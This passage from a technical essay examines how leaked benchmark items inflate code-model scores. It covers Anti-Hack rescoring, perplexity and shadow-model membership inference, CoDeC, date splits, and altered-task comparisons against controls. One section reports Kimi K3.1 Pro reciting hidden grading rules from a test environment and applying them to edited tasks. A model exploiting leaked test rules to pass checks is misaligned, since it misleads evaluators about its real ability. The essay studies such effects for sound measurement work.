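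$$\text{Anti-Hack} = (1-p)\,E_{\text{clean}}$$

The formula also lets us work backwards to the score on the items the model didn't recite. Here are the figures for HumanEval:

| Base model | Recited items | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Implied score on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 100% | 3.66% | 100% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 98.8% | 25.8% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 76.4% | 67.8% | 75% |
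| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 88.7% | 82.6% | 89% |

(The last column is approximate, because Qin and colleagues used the best of three prompt templates for each score.)

ERNIE's score fell from 100% to 3.66% because it recited 158 of the 164 problems. It solved all six of the others, and 3.66% (6/164) is the highest score possible for any model that recited those 158, however good it is at programming. The fall therefore doesn't prove that ERNIE can hardly program.

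The Anti-Hack score for DeepSeek's model is 8.5 points below its original score. The inflation, as defined earlier, is only about 1.7 points, because the model also solved about 75% of the problems it didn't recite. Most of the 8.5-point drop therefore comes from marking solved problems wrong without evidence that the model needed the leak to solve them.

The Anti-Hack score is best read as a lower bound on what the model would have scored without the leak, because it counts every recited item as a failure. The bound holds only if the test detected all the leaked items, since correct answers to undetected ones still count. MiMo solved about 98% of the 43 problems it didn't recite, which may mean that it is very good at HumanEval or that it had seen those problems too.

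The bound depends heavily on the matching rule, as results on HumanEval+ show. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but some different reference solutions. ERNIE recited the descriptions of 98.8% of the problems, but recited both the description and the HumanEval+ solution for only 6.1%. ERNIE's Anti-Hack score is 78.7% under the strict rule, but would be 1.2% if reciting the description were enough to count as a match.

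### Recalling rules from hidden tests

The continuation test is hard to use on models trained for chat, because they often stop after answering. One can instead look for details that appear only in the hidden tests or the reference answer. Qin and colleagues did this with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark in which a model works at a command line and hidden tests check the result.

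Schaeffer and Räuker reported that Kimi K3.1 stated hidden grading rules as if they were instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. A replication used an automatic judge to check for such rules both when the models solved the tasks and when a prewritten start to their reasoning led them to list their instructions.

| Tasks with at least one apparent hidden rule | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
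|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| When listing its instructions | 34 of 66 (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

The difference in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance. The two models disagree on at most ten tasks, and an exact binomial test on a nine-to-one split gives a p-value of about 0.02. The higher rates in the second row are harder to interpret, because asking for a list of instructions can lead the model to make some up.

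The model may also have guessed some rules correctly. In one task, it had to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale, and it listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Music textbooks give standard vocal ranges, so a model trained on them could come close without having seen the test. A match on an arbitrary number or file name would be stronger evidence of leakage.

The model may also have found a rule during the task. Angulo and colleagues describe cases where the answer was still in the test environment, such as in a version history that contained the fix. Qin and colleagues told their judge not to count rules that appeared in earlier tool outputs, which should exclude most such cases.

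One way to detect leakage on an exact-match benchmark is to check the model's correct answers for details that the input doesn't determine, such as a misspelt comment, an odd variable name or an unexplained constant. Yadav and Wilson became suspicious of repair systems like VulRepair this way. A single odd name is weak evidence, because fine-tuning can teach a model a project's naming habits, but several unrelated details in one answer are hard to explain unless the answer was in the training data.

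### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is for a model. For an output of T tokens, τ₁ to τ_T, written in response to the input x, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(\tau_t \mid x, \tau_1, \dots, \tau_{t-1})\right)$$

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the input and the tokens before it. The lowest possible value is 1, which means that the model was certain of every token. If it gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2.

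Perplexity is used to detect leaks because training on a text makes it more predictable to the model. But common code is predictable anyway. Suppose a model gives each of the ten tokens in a getter a probability of 0.9. The perplexity is 1.11, even if the model has never seen that getter. Now take a leaked line in which nine tokens have a probability of 0.9 and one unusual name has a probability of 0.01. Its perplexity is 1.74. Any threshold between the two values would flag the getter as leaked and miss the leaked line.

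Zhou and colleagues tested perplexity on 1,300 of the benchmark items they had labelled by hand, half of them leaked into StarCoder's training data. According to Zhao and colleagues, perplexity correctly classified items as leaked or not leaked only 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was hard, though, because the items labelled as not leaked came from pairs that an automatic search had flagged as similar, so StarCoder had probably trained on something like them.

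Zhao and colleagues then tried perplexity on models they had fine-tuned on benchmark items. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen leaked item looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unleaked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Averaged over eight benchmarks, perplexity reached 0.70 to 0.77 for three models but only 0.31 for the fourth, Microsoft's Phi-2, where leaked items tended to have higher perplexity than unleaked ones.

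One reason for such results may be that the method measured the perplexity of the model's own output, which can be low even when the output is wrong. When the weights are available, it makes more sense to compute the perplexity of the reference answer, since that is the text that may have leaked. Common code will still have low perplexity, whether or not it leaked.

### Membership inference with a shadow model

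Membership inference means estimating from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. To learn what seen items look like, researchers can train a second model, called a shadow model, on data they control. CGMIA, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, applies this to code benchmarks:

1. Fine-tune the shadow model on some of the benchmark's items and hold back an equal number.
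2. Have the shadow model write five solutions to each item in both groups.
3. Train a classifier to tell from these solutions which items the shadow model had seen.
4. Have the suspect model solve the benchmark, and let the classifier judge its solutions.

For each solution, the classifier receives its CodeBLEU (a version of BLEU that also compares program structure), its edit distance from the reference, its perplexity, and whether it passes all the tests. The classifier also receives CodeBERT embeddings of the solutions and the reference. Leaving out the test results lowered each performance measure by at most 0.05, so the method could also work on exact-match benchmarks that have no tests.

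To check the classifier, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the suspect models on a quarter of each benchmark, choosing items the shadow model had not seen. When the shadow and suspect models were the same kind, the classifier's average AUC was 0.89 to 0.95.

Shadow models usually can't match a closed model's architecture. For shadow models with a different architecture from the suspect model, the paper's text gives an AUC of 0.81 to 0.87, but one of its tables includes values from 0.72 to 0.90. No shadow model was best for every suspect. A vote among three different shadow models gave an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90, never worse than the worst single shadow model in the same table.

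Zhao and colleagues also tested CGMIA on a real leak, the 108 APPS problems that Zhou and colleagues had found in StarCoder's training data. They added 108 other APPS problems and ran the classifier on solutions from StarCoder's 7-billion-parameter version. It found 65% to 69% of the leaked problems, which Zhao and colleagues present as evidence of practical value. But only 59% to 64% of the problems it flagged were known leaks, so it must also have flagged roughly 40% of the comparison problems. Its AUC was only 0.62 to 0.65.

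(The paper also gives a Matthews correlation of 0.41 to 0.47 for this test, but its precision and recall imply at most about 0.3.)

Some of the comparison problems may have leaked without anyone noticing, which would make the classifier look worse than it is. But the known leaked problems are probably easier than average, so a classifier that detects correct solutions would flag them even if StarCoder had memorized none of them. In the experiments with deliberate leaks, Zhao and colleagues split the items at random, so differences in difficulty couldn't improve the classifier's results.

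### Whether ten epochs resemble one exposure

The deliberate leaks also differ from ordinary pretraining leaks in how often and how recently the model was trained on the leaked items. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned each suspect model on at most about 700 items for ten epochs, or passes over the data (one passage of the paper says twenty). These items were the last data used to train the model. A leaked file in StarCoder's pretraining data was one among hundreds of millions, and training continued on other files afterwards.

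Zhao and colleagues varied the number of epochs from 5 to 15 and found no significant difference. This doesn't show whether the same holds for data seen once in a huge dataset, because even five passes over a small dataset are far more concentrated exposure. The researchers acknowledge that real leaks may be harder to detect than the ones in their experiment.

CGMIA also detected fine-tuning leaks better than pretraining leaks on StarCoder. The researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version on benchmark items after checking that its pretraining data didn't seem to contain them, and CGMIA reached an average AUC of 0.73. On the real APPS leak, it reached at most 0.65. The two tests used different benchmarks and different sizes of StarCoder, so the type of leak may not explain the whole difference. Still, 0.62 to 0.65 is a better estimate of CGMIA's AUC on pretraining leaks than 0.95.

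The experiments are much closer to another kind of leak. A company may publish a fine-tuned model without its fine-tuning data, and that data may include test items that the model was trained on several times. CGMIA should do better in that case, particularly if the company also names the base model, because a tester can then build the shadow model from the same base.

### Why most flagged items may be innocent

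Zhao and colleagues usually tested CGMIA on sets in which half the items had leaked. In practice, leaked items are often much rarer, and this greatly reduces the precision, the share of flagged items that really leaked. If π is the share of leaked items, R is the detector's recall and F is the share of unleaked items that it flags by mistake, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

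Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items (5%) leaked, and a detector has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. It flags 40 of the 50 leaked items and 95 of the 950 others. Only 40 of the 135 flagged items leaked, so its precision is about 30%. If half the items had leaked, the same detector's precision would have been 89%.

With CGMIA's approximate rates on the real APPS leak (67% recall and a 42% false-alarm rate), precision would be about 8% at the same level of leakage. A list of flagged items would be almost useless for deciding which to remove.

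One can still estimate how many items leaked if the detector's error rates are known:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{share flagged} - F}{R - F}$$

In the example with 1,000 items, this gives (0.135 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 5%. But a small error in F would change the estimate a lot. If the true false-alarm rate were 13% instead of 10%, the same 135 flags would imply that less than 1% of the items had leaked.

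False alarms also distort the comparison between duplicated and clean items. Suppose the model gets 90% of the leaked items and 30% of the others right, and the false alarms are no easier than average. The model would then score about 48% on the 135 flagged items and about 31% on the rest, so a true gap of 60 points would look like 17 points.

Rescoring has a worse problem with CGMIA, whose classifier flags items partly because the model's solutions are correct or close to the reference. The model would therefore score higher on the flagged items than on the rest even if nothing had leaked. Estimating inflation requires a way to identify leaked items that doesn't depend on whether the model got them right.

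### Testing a whole benchmark with CoDeC

Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC) gives one score to a whole dataset, which avoids the problem of judging single items. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) bases the method on the observation that examples from an unfamiliar dataset usually help a model predict another item from it, because they show the format, style and vocabulary. If the model has already trained on the dataset, the examples add little new information and can disrupt its recall of the item.

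For each item x, CoDeC measures the average log-probability of the item's tokens twice, once alone and once after another item from the same dataset. The change is Δ(x). The CoDeC score is the share of the N items for which the extra example lowered the model's confidence:

$$\Delta(x) = \log p_{\text{with example}}(x) - \log p_{\text{alone}}(x), \qquad S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\Delta(x_i) < 0]$$

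If an example lowers the model's confidence on 90 of 100 items, the score is 90%. The method needs the model's probabilities for text that the evaluator supplies, so a service that gives probabilities only for text the model generates isn't enough.

Zawalski and colleagues tested 13 models whose training data they knew. CoDeC separated the datasets that the models had trained on from newer ones with an AUC of 0.999. Average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) had an AUC of 0.757. Adjusting the loss for how much a standard compression program could shrink the text raised the AUC to 0.896, probably because it partly corrects for repetitive text. These AUCs are for whole datasets, so they aren't comparable with CGMIA's figures for single items.

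Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning of contamination and scores below 60% as generally no evidence of it. A very varied dataset can reach 60% without any leak, because its examples have little to do with one another. They therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset, including one older than the benchmark.

A model can have a high CoDeC score even if the test items didn't leak. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on MMLU questions, its CoDeC score was also high for MMLU questions it hadn't seen. A code model fine-tuned on a benchmark's training split will therefore probably have a high CoDeC score on the test split too, even if the two splits share no items. To check for leaked test items, it makes more sense to run CoDeC on the base model.

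Comparing the two splits can still be useful. One Qwen2.5 model had a score of 100% on the training split of GSM8K and 27% on the test split. Its developers had deliberately included the training split in its training data and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test split. The low test score suggests that the removal worked, but it is surprising after the MMLU result because the two splits contain the same kind of question. Perhaps a small dataset within a large training mix affects the score less than fine-tuning on that dataset alone. If so, a low score would be good evidence against heavy exposure to the test items, but a high score would still be ambiguous.

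The largest models also tend to have low scores. Llama-Nemotron-Ultra, with 253 billion parameters, scored below 20% on every benchmark. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that large models rely less on memorisation because they generalise better. But large models can memorise more, so CoDeC may be less sensitive to leaks in them.

### Detectors after chat training and reinforcement learning

CoDeC failed on GPT-OSS 20B, a model that OpenAI trained for chat and reasoning. It gave scores above 99% on every dataset, whether or not the model could have seen the data. Even when the added example was identical to the item, the model's confidence fell. Zawalski and colleagues found that the model tended to end the text and switch to reasoning or dialogue, so its probabilities no longer reflected how well it could continue an ordinary document.

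Chat training doesn't always cause this problem. Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version, for example, had very similar CoDeC scores. Whether the problem appears probably depends on how far the later training has moved the model away from continuing plain text.

Perplexity has a related weakness with reasoning models, which may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before the answer. Once the reasoning contains the solution, the final code is easy to predict, whether or not the model had seen the problem before. Leaving out the reasoning and measuring the answer straight after the question tests the model under conditions that rarely occur in use.

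Reinforcement learning can also leak a benchmark without showing the model any reference answers. The model attempts each problem many times and is rewarded when its solution passes the tests. If the training problems included test problems, the model could learn what the hidden tests require without assigning a higher probability to the reference solution. A detector that checks whether the model finds the reference text familiar would then miss the leak. Kimi K3.1 Pro's recall of hidden rules would fit this explanation, but the model could also have read the rules in a leaked file.

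Before trusting a detector on a chat or reasoning model, one should run it on similar code written after the model's release. If the detector also flags the new code, as CoDeC would have with GPT-OSS 20B, its result can't show that the benchmark leaked. If the developer has also published the base model, the detector is more likely to work on it, but testing the base model can't reveal leakage during later training.

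## Testing on new or altered tasks

A model can't have memorised a task that nobody had written when its training ended. One can therefore look for leakage by comparing its scores on older and newer tasks, without seeing the training data or the model's probabilities. If new tasks are scarce, one can alter old ones so that a remembered answer no longer fits. With either method, the score can also drop for reasons unrelated to leakage, and it is hard to estimate how far it would have dropped without leakage.

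### Splitting the test items by date

A model's training cutoff is the date of the newest data it was trained on, including any fine-tuning data. A date split compares the model's scores on test items from before and after this cutoff. Both sets of items use the same kinds of project, the same filters and the same prompts.

Feng, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *ComplexCodeEval*, built a benchmark that allows this. It contains 3,897 Java and 7,184 Python functions from popular GitHub repositories, with the creation dates of each function's project and file and the date the function was last changed. They tested nine open models from the StarCoder2, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder families, comparing files created before January 2023, which the models may have seen, with files created from 15 September 2023, after every model's cutoff. For code completion, each model received the first half of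 a function and had to write the rest. For code generation, it had to write the whole body from a signature and a description. In both tasks it could also see the rest of the file.

| Average exact match | Older files | Newer files |
|---|---|---|
| Java completion | 1.98% | 0.13% |
| Python completion | 0.93% | 0% |
| Java generation | 0.40% | 0% |
| Python generation | 1.06% | 0% |

Such low rates can still be informative because long answers rarely match by skill alone. The functions in this benchmark average 32 lines in Java and 38 in Python, and many use names the model has no way of knowing. If the expected rate without exposure is close to zero, even a few matches need explaining. Matches in completion are weaker evidence than matches in generation, since the first half of a function may contain the names. We can't use the rates to estimate how much leaked, though, because models can't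 reproduce everything they were trained on.

These averages are based on few exact matches. The scores are all multiples of 1/84, which implies 84 functions per group. For Java completion, the nine models together made 15 exact matches in 756 attempts on older files and one in 756 on newer files. For Python completion, they made seven on older files and none on newer files. But all nine models attempted the same functions, so several matches may be for one easy function. StarCoder2's smallest version alone matched five older Java functions, so the models matched at least five different older functions and one newer one. Five against one could easily be chance, unlike 15 against one. Anyone who repeats this test should list the matched functions and read them.

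The models' average BLEU scores for completion were also higher on older files, by 5.0 points in Java and 7.3 in Python. More than half of the Java difference comes from one model, CodeLlama-13B, which scored 53.7 on older files and 29.4 on newer ones. The smaller and larger CodeLlama models' scores differed by less than 4 points between older and newer files. Without CodeLlama-13B, the average Java difference is 2.6 points.

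A file's date may not match the age of its code. Old code may have been copied into a new file. A function in an old file may also have changed since the cutoff, in which case the model never saw the version that the scorer uses. It makes sense to select the newer group by the file's creation date and the older group by the date of the function's last change.

### Old and new bugs for RepairLLaMA

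In *RepairLLaMA*, Silva, Fang and Monperrus (2023) combined a date split with a search of the fine-tuning data. They used LoRA to fine-tune CodeLlama-7B on 30,000 to 50,000 pairs of buggy and corrected Java functions from the Megadiff collection. Their main test set was 488 bugs from Defects4J. They found no Defects4J sample identical to one in Megadiff, but the fixes for three bugs included a function that also occurred in Megadiff. They excluded those three bugs when testing the fine-tuned models.

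This search couldn't rule out leakage into CodeLlama's pretraining data, so Silva and colleagues added two newer test sets. GitBug-Java contains 90 bugs from 2023, after the September 2022 cutoff they give for CodeLlama. Feng and colleagues list the cutoff as January 2023, so it is safer to leave a few months between the cutoff and the first new item. HumanEval-Java contains 162 artificial bugs. It offers less protection against leakage because the bugs are new but the correct programs are Java versions of HumanEval solutions.

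Each model proposed ten patches per bug. The table gives the share of bugs for which one of the ten was identical to the developers' fix, with the same form of input before and after fine-tuning:

| | Defects4J | GitBug-Java |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama before fine-tuning | 10.2% | 12.2% |
| RepairLLaMA | 25.4% | 16.7% |
| Fine-tuning gain | 15.2 points | 4.4 points |

Before fine-tuning, CodeLlama did about as well on the new bugs as on the old ones, so there is no sign that it recalled the old fixes from pretraining. The fine-tuning gain was 10.7 points larger on the old bugs, as would be expected if Megadiff contained near-duplicates that the search for identical samples had missed. The margin of error on the 10.7 points is between 5 and 12 points, depending on how many bugs both models fixed. With the input format that suited the base model best, the difference falls to 7 points.

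Function length is also a plausible explanation, and it doesn't involve leaked or duplicated data. Silva and colleagues counted the possible code regions in each buggy function, which is N(N + 1)/2 for a function of N lines. Their counts imply that a quarter of the GitBug-Java functions have about 130 lines or more, compared with 41 or more for Defects4J. The fine-tuning examples were all shorter than 1,024 tokens, so the model may have learned little from them about functions as long as those in GitBug-Java.

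Results from a second model make duplicates look less likely as the main cause. DeepSeek-Coder, fully fine-tuned on Megadiff, gained 6.6 points on the old bugs and 4.4 on the new ones. Duplicates should have helped this model too, though it had less to gain on the old bugs because it got 17.2% of them right before fine-tuning.

### Changing a task that the model may know

Altering an existing task is often cheaper than collecting new ones. Here is a small function with two altered versions:

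```python
# Original: return the users' names in alphabetical order
def list_names(users): return sorted(u.name for u in users)

# Renamed: return the records' labels in alphabetical order
def get_labels(records): return sorted(r.label for r in records)

# New requirement: return the users' names in reverse alphabetical order
def list_names(users): return sorted((u.name for u in users), reverse=True)
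```

Renaming identifiers or reordering independent statements preserves the meaning of the task. The problem should be about as hard as before, so a drop in score means the model depends on the original wording or layout. It may have memorized the text, or it may just work better with familiar names. A steady score doesn't rule out memorization, because a model that has memorized the solution may still be able to substitute the new names.

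Changing a task's requirement so that the original answer becomes wrong tests whether the model follows the task it is given. A wrong answer alone is weak evidence of memorization, since the new task may be harder, but a model that gives the original answer provides much stronger evidence. Evaluators should therefore report, beside the score, how many outputs match the original reference answer, or pass the original tests while failing the new ones.

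A model can also give the old answer to an altered task out of general coding habit. Most code sorts in ascending order, so a model that has never seen `list_names` might overlook the word "reverse". Changing an arbitrary detail, such as an unusual constant, gives clearer evidence of memorization. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict one of the hidden grading rules that Kimi K3.1 had stated. The model kept applying the old rule, which is hard to explain as a general coding habit.

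### MaxxBench and its replication

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released in October 2026, applies such edits to tasks for coding agents. It starts from DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks in 91 open-source projects. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that DeepSWE's makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, which limits leakage through GitHub. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. Many agents scored much lower on the altered tasks.

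In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same 89 tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. They ran each original task four times and each altered task twice, so each drop has a margin of error of about 8 points if every attempt is independent, and probably more if attempts are grouped by task.

The drops are therefore probably real, but they don't show that test items leaked. Qin and colleagues treat them as possible signs of what they call benchmaxxing, where a developer tunes a model towards a benchmark, for example with similar synthetic tasks, without training on the test items themselves. A simpler possible explanation is that the edits just made the tasks harder, which would fit the similar drops in the two strong models' scores. The replication can't separate these possibilities because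 it didn't include a model known not to have seen DeepSWE.

### Why scores drop without leakage

New tasks may be harder than old ones, sometimes on purpose. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a new version of a coding benchmark, the reference solutions change 89% more lines than in version 1.1, and the codebases are 25% larger. All six models that Cognition lists for both versions scored lower on the new one, by 9 to 26 points. Greater difficulty can evidently lower scores as much as the altered tasks in MaxxBench did. It may also affect some models much more than others, although overfitting to the old version could explain part of that spread.

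Newer code may also use libraries or conventions that weren't in the model's training data. This can affect ComplexCodeEval because every function in it must call a popular library. If a library renamed a function after the cutoff, a model that writes the old name fails exact match even if its code is otherwise correct.

Models can be sensitive to wording without having memorised anything. Feng and colleagues compared two descriptions of the same Python functions, one by the original developers and one by a language model. The generated descriptions raised the average CodeBLEU by 3.3 points, slightly more than the 3.1-point gap between older and newer Python files in code generation. Rewording the descriptions could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between old and new code.

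Finally, the new tests may be wrong. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes a valid solution that failed because the tests imported a symbol that existed only in the original author's code. Before using an altered task, one should check that the new reference solution passes the new tests and that the old solution fails them. A second correct solution, written by someone who hasn't seen the first, helps catch tests that are too narrow.

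### Comparing the drop with an unexposed control

All these effects should also lower the score of a model that has never seen the original tasks. One can therefore run such a model, the control, on both versions and subtract its drop from the drop of the suspect model. With M for the suspect model and C for the control:

$$\text{excess drop} = (E^{M}_{\text{original}} - E^{M}_{\text{altered}}) - (E^{C}_{\text{original}} - E^{C}_{\text{altered}})$$

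The same formula works for a date split, with old and new items in place of original and altered ones. Here is an invented example with 200 tasks:

| | Original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 70% | 48% | 22 points |
| Control | 60% | 52% | 8 points |

The excess drop is 14 points. Suppose the suspect model solved 52 tasks only in their original form and 8 only in their altered form, while the control solved 28 only in the original form and 12 only in the altered form. The margin of error is then about 9 points, so the excess is probably real but could be anywhere from 5 to 23 points.

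The subtraction assumes that, without leakage, both models would have lost the same number of points after the edits. If they would instead have lost the same proportion of their scores, then the suspect, like the control, would have lost 13% of its score. It would have fallen from 70% to about 61%, leaving an excess of nearly 13 points. The conclusion hardly changes here, but it can when the two models start far apart. It is best to use controls of similar ability to the suspect, and more than one, given how unevenly the FrontierCode scores fell. If three unexposed models drop by 4, 8 and 18 points, a drop of 22 is much less unusual.

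Both models also need to score high enough on the original tasks for a drop to show. *RealSWE* (2026), which rewrites coding tasks as realistic user requests, left out DeepSWE for this reason. Only 19 DeepSWE tasks were suitable, and the strongest of the four models considered solved none of them in their original form.

A model older than the benchmark may be a suitable control, though such models are often weaker. For a fine-tuned model, the best control is the same base model fine-tuned without the suspected duplicates, because it will be about as sensitive to names and wording as the model being tested. This comparison won't reveal pretraining leakage, which both models share.

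Programmers can serve as a control too. For each task, half of them can solve the original version and half the altered one, so nobody sees both. If they do equally well on both, the altered tasks are probably not much harder and their tests are probably fair. But people don't share a model's sensitivity to unusual names, so this comparison can't rule out fragility as the cause of the model's drop in score.

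### When exact match needs execution tests

Exact match works reasonably well for a date split, because developers wrote the reference answers for both groups of items. It works poorly for altered tasks, because someone has to write new reference answers, which may differ in style from the originals. A model fine-tuned on the benchmark's conventions may then solve an altered task correctly without matching the reference.

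Suppose a model solves a share C of the tasks correctly, and a share m of its correct answers match the reference token for token. If every reference is correct, the exact-match score is their product:

$$E = C \times m$$

If a model solves half of the tasks in both the original and altered versions, but the share of its correct solutions that exactly match the reference falls from 80% to 50%, its exact-match score drops from 40% to 25%. That looks like a serious loss of ability, although the model solves as many tasks as before.

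The results for RepairLLaMA show how much m can vary. On Defects4J, the researchers judged 144 of their model's fixes correct, and 124 of those (86%) matched the developers' fix exactly. On HumanEval-Java, 75 of RepairLLaMA's 109 correct fixes (69%) were exact matches, compared with 64 of GPT-4's 116 (55%). RepairLLaMA therefore has more exact matches than GPT-4 on HumanEval-Java but fewer correct fixes overall.

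Execution tests are needed whenever an edit changes the requirement or requires a new reference answer. For simple renaming, exact match still works if the old reference is renamed the same way, though running the tests too would show whether the remaining mismatches matter. Passing the tests doesn't prove that a solution is correct. RepairLLaMA produced patches that passed all the tests for 195 Defects4J bugs, but Silva and colleagues judged only 144 of those bugs to be correctly fixed.

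Exact match is still useful for one purpose on altered tasks, finding outputs identical to the old reference answer. If that answer is long and the new requirement makes it wrong, even a few such outputs are strong evidence of recall.

### Benchmarks for models with 2026 cutoffs

Many benchmarks that once contained new code are now too old. The newer files in ComplexCodeEval's comparison date from late 2023 and early 2024, and GitBug-Java's bugs are from 2023, so neither is new to a model with a 2026 cutoff. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on GitHub issues, has the same problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives contamination and flawed tests as reasons for dropping it.

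LiveCodeBench Pro can still supply new tasks if one selects programming contests held after the model's cutoff. Kadam (2026) did this in *Beyond Passing Tests*, which compares ten techniques for improving generated code. On HumanEval+, almost every technique lowered the scores of the two strongest models, in one case by 9.94 points. On contests held after all the models' cutoffs, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. Kadam concludes that much of the loss was specific to HumanEval+, which has probably leaked and where the strongest models already score near the maximum. A leaked benchmark can therefore mislead people about both how good a model is and which technique to use.

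A recent release date doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is free of leaked data. FrontierCode 2.0 came out in October 2026, but its tasks come from open-source repositories, so some of the code may be much older. DeepSWE's tasks were new at release, but developers can now include them in training data. Engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote new tasks for *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which came out in November. Those tasks should be new to models trained before then, but later models may be trained on them.

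Another option is to test on private code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks from production codebases that the company licensed from other businesses and that aren't on the public internet. (This benchmark is separate from *RealSWE*.) The leading system solved 38.8% over repeated attempts, but the benchmark has only ten tasks, so the margin of error would be about 30 points if attempts at the same task always had the same result.

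DeepSWE, FrontierCode and LiveCodeBench Pro also score code on its behavior or quality, so they can't directly check a high exact-match score. Explaining a score on C#-to-Java translation requires new translation pairs, preferably collected from the same projects and with the same filters as the original test set. The new score is worth publishing beside the old one. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every coding leaderboard should report its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

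Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that regularly refreshing a test takes a lot of work and makes it hard to compare models over time. They propose publishing test questions only as a model's internal numerical state, which other models could use after a conversion step but which would be unsuitable for training. However, the reference answers would remain in plain text, and on an exact-match benchmark those are the strings a model would need to memorise.
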